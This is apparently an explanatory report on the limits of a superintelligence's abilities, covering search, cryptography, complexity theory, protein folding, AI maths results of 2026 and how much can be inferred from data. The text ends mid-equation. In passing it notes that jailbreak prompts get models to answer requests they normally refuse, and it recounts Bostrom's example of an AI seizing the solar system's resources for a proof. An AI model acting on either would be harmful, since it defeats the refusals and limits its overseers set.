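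Their analysis has some drawbacks. It classes "Lizzie can win the prize", on the subjective reading, as neither definitely true nor definitely false. In reply to Kenny, they similarly accept that on one particular draw the person can draw red or can draw black, though neither "can draw red" nor "can draw black" is definitely true. For the safe, with its three chances in a million, a plain "no" would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that they never explain what makes an action practically available, which itself depends on what the agent is able to do. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, similarly object that accounts of this kind take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain ability without presupposing it, but it matters less for the safe, where nobody doubts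 that the agent can dial.

### When success is a fluke

Political philosophers have the same argument about "feasible", which they use more strictly than the last section did. Lawford-Smith (2011) points out that if the word meant only conceptually or metaphysically possible, nearly everything political philosophers suggest would be feasible, including anarchist proposals and the various utopias. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Others make this more exact by requiring a reasonable probability of success if the agent tries. Feasibility in this sense is closer to what this report calls capability.

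People who defend ambitious proposals often appeal to history. Southwood and Wiens, in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, mention the abolition of slavery and votes for women, which seemed infeasible before they happened. But they argue that something can happen without having been feasible. In their view, an outcome is feasible only if reaching it would not be a fluke, and some things that happen are flukes. If a burglar opens a safe with a million combinations on the second try, that doesn't show that the burglar was able to open it.

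This limits what an existence proof can do. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould which had drifted onto one of his culture plates was killing the bacteria around it, and this led to penicillin. His discovery proves that penicillin is possible. It doesn't prove that a bacteriologist who set out in 1927 to find such a drug would have succeeded. (Later researchers did find other antibiotics by screening soil microbes systematically, which is much better evidence of an ability.)

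### What a machine can do

Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the idea of "trying" to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM might write anything a language model could. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce any given 100-token passage about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. It therefore has some chance of printing the recipe for a cure, but nobody would call it capable of medical research.

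They propose that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" in a thin sense, meaning only that trying to do the task is the best explanation of the model's output. To test for this, they suggest checking that the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets 23 + 34 right, but keeps answering 57 when the numbers change.

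The same test works on safes. Suppose a machine always dials 27-18-28 first. It would open the physicist's safe every time, so in one sense it is reliable. But if he changed the combination, the machine would still dial 27-18-28 first. Harding and Sharadin give a real example in BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes whenever the statements shared enough words. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

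The phrase "some background conditions" risks bringing back the old problem, because the conditions could include the answer. If the prompt may contain the safe's combination, any model that can copy can open the safe. The test catches the simplest version of this, since the model would still copy the old number after the owner changed the lock, but hints are harder to deal with. For claims about superintelligence, it seems best to allow only conditions that someone could set up without already having the answer.

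### Choosing an account for superintelligence

With that restriction, Harding and Sharadin's account fits claims about superintelligence best. For these claims, "reliably" should cover the different ways the world might be, given what the agent knows at the start. In the Alzheimer's example, the evidence didn't settle whether protein deposits kill the cells or an earlier process causes both. A plan that works only if the deposits are to blame is like always dialling 0. But a plan that starts with an experiment to find out, then picks the treatment to match, could work in either case, so the agent needs to know at the start only how to find out which treatment works. The agent must also be able to work out the plan with the computation it has, which the logics of strategy don't require.

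An agent can succeed reliably without knowing that it can. This is one reason to prefer reliable success, as a test of ability, to the knowledge that Mandelkern and his co-authors usually require. Suppose the owner secretly breaks the lock so that every combination opens it. Anybody who tries will now succeed, although nobody outside knows this. *I Would If I Could* (2026) allows for such cases in a logic where someone can give an agent new actions, and which treats who finds out as a separate question. A trained system might likewise succeed at a task for years without containing anything that should be called knowledge.

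One objection to this choice is that it departs from ordinary usage in Lehrer's case. It counts a system that would succeed if it tried as capable, even if training has given the system an aversion like the one in that case and it never tries. That seems right for this purpose, because such an aversion may not last and what a system would choose to do is a separate question. Harding and Sharadin note that "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

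Reliability is also hard to define for something that can happen only once, such as the first cure for a disease. Harding and Sharadin admit that their test can break down for very specific tasks, because every change to the input may be relevant. Judging reliability by what the agent's evidence leaves open avoids this problem, but we don't know what evidence a superintelligence would have. A defender of the simple inference could fairly object that this standard is often impossible to apply, whereas anyone can check whether something breaks the laws of physics. That difficulty should make us less confident about what a superintelligence could do, but checking against the laws of physics still doesn't test ability. We can sometimes give a definite answer, as with the bare safe, where we know that no available evidence favours any combination.

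Finally, no account specifies how reliably a system must succeed to count as able. Mandelkern and his co-authors observe that we say the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very hard shot even if he misses half the time. Harding and Sharadin add that for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be enough to worry about. Small chances also add up when a system can be copied. If 333,334 copies each get three tries at the safe and guess independently, the chance that at least one of them opens it is about 63 per cent. If they divide the combinations among themselves, one of them is certain to open it. To do that, each copy has to know which combinations the others will try. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) treats knowledge of what other agents will do as something to model separately from knowledge of the game. Since extra tries raise the chance of success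 even though no copy guesses any better than the child did, anyone who claims that a system can't do something should specify how many tries it gets.

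## Search: when a solution that exists can be found

The copies can divide the safe's combinations among themselves because there are only a million. Most things worth finding lie in a much larger search space, the set of candidate plans, designs or proofs an agent has to choose among. With 30 symbols available, there are about 10²⁹⁵⁴ possible pages of 2,000 characters. If a description of a cure for Alzheimer's disease fits on one page, it is among them. So is every short letter anyone has written to a bank, and people write those without much trouble, so the size of a search space doesn't by itself make a search hopeless.

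The size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard the search is, partly because solutions may be common. There are 9 × 10⁹⁹ whole numbers with a hundred digits, and roughly one in 230 is prime. A computer can test whether such a number is prime in a fraction of a second, so someone who wants a hundred-digit prime can guess at random and will usually find one within a few hundred tries.

How long a search takes also depends on what the searcher learns from a failed guess, even when the search space and the answer stay the same. Suppose someone picks a number between 1 and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). If they answer each guess only with "right" or "wrong", a machine making a billion guesses a second will need about twenty trillion years on average. If they answer "higher" or "lower", anyone can find the number in about a hundred guesses by halving the range each time.

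Many real problems have some regularity that lets a searcher discard large numbers of candidates at once, though few help as much as the second game. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but people solve these puzzles by hand without trying most of the keys. They notice that a one-letter word is probably "a" or "I", and that the most common letter probably stands for "e".

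### Taking the best of many tries

An agent that knows nothing useful about a problem can still generate candidates at random and keep the best, if it can tell good ones from bad. Suppose their quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that one candidate beats the average by more than x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N candidates will be somewhere near the point that about one of them should pass, where N × e^(−x²/2) = 1. Solving for x gives

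x ≈ √(2 ln N).

Squaring N doubles ln N, so it multiplies x by only √2, about 1.4. The formula slightly overestimates x for practical values of N, so the table gives more exact values. It also converts them to the height of the tallest man in a random group, if heights followed a bell curve with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7.

| Men in the group | Expected tallest, in standard deviations above average | Height |
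|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | 198 cm |
| A million | 4.9 | 209 cm |
| A trillion | 7.1 | 225 cm |

A trillion is far more men than have ever lived, yet the tallest of them would be only 16 centimetres taller than the tallest of a million. A superintelligence that spent a million times more computing power on blind guesses would get similarly little for it. (Some things have heavier tails than the bell curve. If a few start-ups are worth thousands of times more than a typical one, sampling more of them pays much better.)

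Plant breeders get more improvement from the same number of plants by working in rounds. The best of 100 plants should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If a breeder could grow the next 100 from that plant, and continue for ten rounds, the thousand plants would give a gain of about 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 from a single batch of a thousand. This assumes that every round offers as much variation as the first and that offspring keep all of their parent's advantage. Both assumptions are too generous for real breeding, but the difference is so large that rounds would beat the single batch even under much less favourable ones. This kind of search doesn't work on the bare safe, because a combination that is one digit off is no better than any other wrong one.

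### The energy needed to try every key

Cipher designers try to make their keys behave like the combinations of the bare safe. With a good cipher, a key that is nearly right produces the same gibberish as any other wrong key, and the obvious attack is to try them all. Physics puts a price on that. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

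1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose a machine erases a single bit for each key it counts through, which is far less than any real computer does. For keys of 128 and 256 bits, the totals are

2¹²⁸ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10¹⁸ joules

2²⁵⁶ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The world uses 10¹⁸ joules in about fourteen hours, so this minimum wouldn't by itself protect a 128-bit key from an attacker willing to use that much energy. Time would be the bigger obstacle, since a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. For a 256-bit key, the minimum is about as much energy as three trillion stars like the Sun give off over their lifetimes, and the Milky Way has only a few hundred billion stars.

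There are some ways to reduce the energy needed. A machine as cold as empty space would need about a hundredth as much. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases almost nothing, could in principle avoid most of the energy use. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among 2²⁵⁶ in about 2¹²⁸ steps. But that is still a great many steps, and they can't easily be divided among machines.

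The calculation adds up the resources needed to try each key, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer method that tries fewer. The cryptogram has about 2⁸⁸ keys, yet people can solve it with a pencil. RSA, which protects much of the internet, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two primes. For a 2,048-bit number, trying every possible divisor would take about 2¹⁰²³ steps, but the best published methods need roughly 2¹¹². Known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher, save much less work. The best-known general attack on its 256-bit version, from 2011, still needs about 2²⁵⁴ steps. Nobody has proved that AES has no weakness, and a superintelligence might well find one if it exists. Otherwise, the attacker will have to steal the key.

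### Hard in the worst case

Anyone with a message and its encrypted version can check a proposed key in a moment, but finding the key is hard. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) describes P versus NP as the question of whether every problem whose solution can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly. Here "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026.

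Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that if AI solves the P versus NP problem, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk. The risk depends on the answer. A proof that P and NP differ would leave every cipher as safe as before. Even a proof that they are the same would threaten banks only if it came with a method fast enough to break keys of the length banks use.

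A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of 3-SAT quickly.

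This result is about solving every instance, so it is a much weaker limit on what an agent can do. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve close relatives of 3-SAT, some with millions of variables, in minutes or hours. The programs can do this because the conditions that describe a real circuit are highly regular. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-making problem and proved that none was shorter. A route one per cent longer than the shortest is much easier to find and would be good enough for a delivery company.

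Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects replies to people who expect complexity theory to keep AI weak. Gwern argues that the theory describes how the computing resources needed grow with the size of a problem, but leaves out constant factors and the option of buying more computers. An agent can also accept an approximate answer or work around the problem. It may not need to solve much more than people can, since a small advantage in intelligence can make a large difference to who wins.

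These are good replies to someone who claims that NP-hardness makes a powerful AI impossible, but much weaker reasons to think that a particular search will succeed. Some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones, and cryptographers look for such problems. Approximation doesn't always help either. Setting the variables in a 3-SAT problem by coin flips satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, since all three parts of a condition fail only one time in eight. Guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every condition. A lot therefore depends on where the instance came from. An engineer can choose a design that is easy to analyse, whereas someone attacking a cipher faces an instance that an opponent chose for its difficulty.

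Theorems about growth can be just as uninformative when they remove a limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT instances grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, but OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had disproved it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Two of the people who formulated the hypothesis agreed to help examine the proof, though Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that they asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that there was still no verdict on 7 November.

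Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, works out how large an input must be before the new method would help, without judging whether the proof is correct. Even the better version of the method tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. If the proof is correct, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), one of the field's main assumptions, is false, but the method would not make 3-SAT problems faster to solve on any computer that could be built.

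A result in the opposite direction came a month later. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day of a conjecture related to P ≠ NP. The conjecture is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width, n. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum that grows as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. For a table 1,000 wide, with c set to 1 for illustration, the minimum would be about half a million operations, fewer than it takes to read the table's million entries. The bound therefore wouldn't show that the permanent is infeasible to compute at that size, although it may be.

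### Protein folding

Proteins are a good test, because people had strong theoretical reasons to expect predicting their shapes to be intractable, and then a machine did it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, on which its function largely depends. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could never find this shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second.

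In 1993 Ron Unger and John Moult proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model of a protein. In 1998 two teams proved the same for an even simpler model, with only two kinds of amino acid on the points of a grid. Predicting protein shapes mattered to arguments about superintelligence because in some scenarios an AI designs proteins as a first step towards nanotechnology. Before 2020, people on online forums disagreed about whether even a superintelligence could predict these shapes.

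In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best entry. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

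The theorems cover every chain that the model allows, including ones that no organism has ever made, so AlphaFold did not refute them. Evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably, because an animal whose proteins tangle is likely to die, so the instances that biologists care about are unusually easy. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, since two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch, rather than searching for the lowest energy. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over decades. Without those measurements, the same program would have had little to learn from, so its success is evidence of what search and data can do together.

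Much of the subject remains unsolved in 2026. A predicted shape is static, so it doesn't show how the chain folds, how quickly it folds, or how the protein moves as it works. Many proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. Predictions are less dependable for proteins with few known relatives, for the effects of a single mutation, and for how an antibody binds to its target. Knowing a protein's shape is often not enough to know what it does.

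Designing proteins to build with is easier than predicting how every protein folds. Drexler pointed out in 1981 that a designer can choose chains that fold predictably and ignore the rest. Designers have since made many proteins unlike any in nature. So an NP-hardness proof for folding is a poor reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't design a molecular machine. Whether it could do so without new experiments depends mainly on what evidence it already has.

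### Winning strategies that nobody knows

Search can also fail when a solution is mathematically guaranteed to exist. Hex is a two-player board game, usually played on a diamond-shaped board of 11 × 11 hexagonal cells. Players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so there are no draws. In a finite game without draws, hidden information or chance, one player must have a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the other player does.

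One of the players in Hex must have a winning strategy, and around 1949 the mathematician John Nash proved that it is the first player. Suppose instead that the second player had one. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and from then on follow the second player's strategy. If the strategy ever called for the cell with the ignored stone, the first player could place a new stone anywhere and ignore that one. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. But then both players would have winning strategies, which is impossible.

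In the game of Hex, there is a proof that the first player can always win on a board of any size, but it doesn't give a single useful move. By 2013 researchers had used computers to determine which opening moves win on a 9 × 9 board and to find one winning opening on a 10 × 10 board. The standard 11 × 11 board has up to 3¹²¹ arrangements of stones, about 5 × 10⁵⁷. Both players can see the whole board, so finding the winning strategy takes only enough computation. However, a good player can win nearly every game against a weaker one without a perfect strategy, and the same would be true of a superintelligence in a contest with people.

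Roko, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has offered a "nonconstructive existence proof" of aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people would want. The proof is a reply to people who say that aligned superintelligence may be impossible even in principle. Roko argues, roughly, that people can bring about only finitely many states of the world, because the instructions for reaching any of them have to fit into human brains. One of those states must be at least as good as all the others by human standards. A lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a fixed output, could give the instructions for reaching that state, and a finite circuit can hold a finite table. So a machine could exist that would get people the best outcome they could have reached.

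Readers objected that a lookup table isn't obviously a superintelligence. Roko replied by asking what more anyone could want than the best possible outcome. One reader also objected that people want the world to go on being good indefinitely, rather than arrive at one ideal state, and that perhaps no world with a superintelligence in it can do that safely. Roko thought the same argument would work for processes. The reader was never persuaded by the proof, but came to accept its conclusion for the simpler reason that a very capable system could choose to do nothing. That may be right, though a machine that does nothing is aligned only in a very weak sense.

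Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only the first premise, possibility. A table for inputs of 1,000 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, and to fill them in correctly somebody would already have to know the right response to every input. In that respect the table is much like the strategy "dial the right number". There is also no known test for an aligned superintelligence. In Hex, by contrast, players know exactly what a winning strategy is and, given enough time, could recognise one by checking it against every reply.

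One commenter sketched a constructive version, in which a superintelligence predicts how people would rate every state they could reach and then picks the highest-rated one. The objection was that such a search is dangerous. Choosing the best of 20 local childminders by some score is probably fine, but choosing the best of all possible arrangements of matter the size of a childminder is not. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The best-scoring of a million candidates will then appear to be about 6.9 standard deviations better than average but will really be only about 3.4 better. If large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, nearly all of the winner's score may be error. The commenter's plan tries to deal with this by marking candidates down for uncertainty, and more heavily the larger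 the search, but that works only if the system can identify where its predictions are unreliable.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has a reliable test for proofs. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so a searcher can discard failed attempts automatically. Finding a proof is still hard, because the number of possible texts is enormous and deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-hard in general.

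*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured how well AI systems do at this under controlled conditions. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, and Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures written in Lean. Each of five models made one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with no human help, up to 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

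Astra also made further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts help when each one has a fair chance of success. If Astra's chance on problem 548 is one in three, and attempts are independent, then at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. But its 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, all failed, which doesn't settle whether those problems were beyond it. Some problems could also be solved in more than one way. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem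 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

The answer to problem 1 is itself partly non-constructive. Erdős asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have this property, and the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. He conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough, but the proof doesn't show how large n must be. Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably supply this.

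The successful attempts cost little compared with the whole search. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and of all the attempts together at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Companies' announcements can make the search look cheaper. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about this kind of evidence, that companies announce their successes but not their failures.

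The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model produced almost all of its results from a single agent and a single prompt. If so, the improvement over Astra came mainly from what happened within each attempt, although a single attempt may have used a lot of computing power.

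Sometimes a search fails because everyone is looking for the wrong thing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used existing mathematical tools to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people's progress had probably been limited by their belief that the conjecture was true. A superintelligence might find some results simply because it tried to disprove conjectures as well as prove them.

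It is also very hard to judge in advance how much computation a search will need. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. His point was about the AI's goals, but the story would have seemed odd if people had expected a proof to take little computation. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. They used far less computation than the AI in Bostrom's story. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have confirmed with several proof-checkers that every step is valid.

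## Evidence: what can be inferred from the data at hand

The one-time pad is a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. The sender and receiver share a key of random letters as long as the message, keep it secret, and use it only once. To encrypt, the sender numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25, adds each letter of the key to the letter in the same position in the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25.

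Suppose a spy intercepts the letters KQRB. If the key is OQJI, the message is WAIT. (W is 22 and O is 14, which makes 36, and 36 − 26 = 10, which is K.) But if the key is FFNX, the message is FLEE. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible keys, and each turns KQRB into a different string of four letters, so every four-letter message has exactly one key that fits. The sender chose the key at random, so all of these keys are equally likely, and the intercepted letters leave every four-letter message exactly as probable as it was before.

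An attacker who could try every AES key would recognise the right one, because only that key would produce readable text. Trying every key of a one-time pad would produce every possible message of the same length, and even a fast method for every problem in NP wouldn't show which one was sent. This limit is information-theoretic, meaning that it is set by what the data contain, and no amount of computation removes it.

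The limit applies only to the intercepted letters. A superintelligence could steal the key, or guess that the message was FLEE because the person who received it bought a train ticket an hour later. It could also exploit a mistake, such as reusing a key. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pages of its one-time pads twice. When two messages share a key, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is far from random. American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages, largely because of this reuse.

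### Measuring evidence in bits

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between two hypotheses. With logarithms to base 2, it says

log₂(new odds) = log₂(old odds) + log₂(P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)),

where P(D | H₁) is the probability of getting the data D if hypothesis H₁ is true. The last term is the evidence for H₁ over H₂, in bits. One bit doubles the odds and ten bits multiply them by about a thousand. A hypothesis that starts at a million to one against needs about 20 bits to reach even odds.

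With the one-time pad, the ciphertext KQRB has a probability of 1 in 456,976 whether the message is WAIT or FLEE. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so KQRB gives zero bits of evidence for one message over the other. Data favour one hypothesis over another only when the data are more probable under one than the other.

In the Alzheimer's example, the protein deposits could be the cause of the cell deaths or only a by-product. If both explanations predict deposits in 95 per cent of patients, then a million more post-mortems with that result would provide no evidence for one over the other. Now suppose doctors have a drug that removes the deposits, with an 80 per cent chance of working if the deposits are the cause and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. If it works, that is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits of evidence that the deposits are the cause.

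We can also calculate how much data a search needs before it can succeed. A newspaper cryptogram has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys, so it takes about 88 bits to single one out. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, but English is so repetitive that each letter of ordinary text carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits, is how much information each letter of the cryptogram gives about the key, so about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters should be enough to determine the answer. With much less text, several keys will usually give sensible readings, and even the cleverest solver can't know which is right. Most people need more than the minimum, so a superintelligence could manage with less text than they do, but it would still need the minimum.

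### The falling apple

In his short story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, he writes, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess Einstein's theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading.

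Considering a theory requires no evidence. As Yudkowsky points out, Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it. A superintelligence that had explored enough mathematics might have general relativity among its candidate theories before it received any data from the camera. To establish the theory, it would need data that general relativity predicts better than rival theories do.

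titotal recognises that the passage could be only about inventing the equations, but attacks a stronger reading. On that reading, three frames of the apple would put Newton's gravity near the top of the system's list, and one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. The phrase "under direct consideration" does suggest more than a place on a very long list, so this isn't unfair. But it's a good deal more than Yudkowsky says.

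titotal concedes that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle will have moved further than those near its edge, and some will have disappeared on one side while others appear on the other. From this the system could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show it speeding up. After that the returns fall quickly, because once the system knows that the acceleration is constant, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The size of the file is a poor measure of the evidence in it. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on.

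Constant acceleration is still a long way from Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side both speed up downwards, and neither visibly moves towards the other. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, the gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one by about 1.3 nanometres. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in calculating the acceleration, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

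Other explanations fit the fall just as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the system must assume an object outside the frame about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

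The spaceship is a slightly awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from much the same thought. He imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space, and realised that objects dropped there would seem to fall just as they do on Earth. A system that noticed the resemblance would have one good reason to think of general relativity, but it would have no evidence favouring that theory over Newton's, which also predicts that the apple falls.

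### What an ideal reasoner could infer

Some readers objected that titotal should have imagined an ideal reasoner instead of a clever physicist. They meant one that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that no computer can fully carry out. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data. A program L bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and the method discards any program whose output doesn't match the data. One reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, whereas a few images contain a couple of megabytes. That could be plenty of data to pick out the right laws.

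However, to reproduce the pictures, the program also needs a description of the camera, the planet and the apple. Another reader pointed out that this description would be much longer than the laws of physics. Most of those megabytes describe things like the speckles on the apple's skin, which don't depend on the theory of gravity. Suppose a program that uses general relativity is 500 bits longer than one in which everything simply accelerates downwards. It can make up the difference only by predicting the pixels better, and in these frames both programs predict the same pixels.

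One reader argued that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry. Einstein's equations are hard to solve on a computer, but they can be stated in one line. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, but later accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. A system with three frames of an apple wouldn't know that physics.

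This exchange makes the modest version of Yudkowsky's claim quite plausible. A superintelligence could well write down general relativity among its first few theories of gravity. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and nobody has shown that one language is the right one. If the data don't favour either theory, their order on the list will depend on the choice of language.

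Other readers objected to the computer graphics because a real photograph usually has shadows and a background, and because real apples and grass couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world. They depend on chemistry and on light from a star that runs on nuclear reactions. This is a good reply if the question is about physics in general. Classical physics can't explain why atoms are stable, so the existence of a solid apple is evidence for something like quantum mechanics. But it gives little support for general relativity, since an apple would look the same if gravity followed Newton's law exactly. A webcam is also poorly suited to studying chemistry, because it records only the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point, and identifying a substance by its light usually takes a full spectrum.

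### The size of the effect

At the Earth's surface, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's theory are roughly of the size

GM/(rc²) = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5.97 × 10²⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × (3.00 × 10⁸)²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

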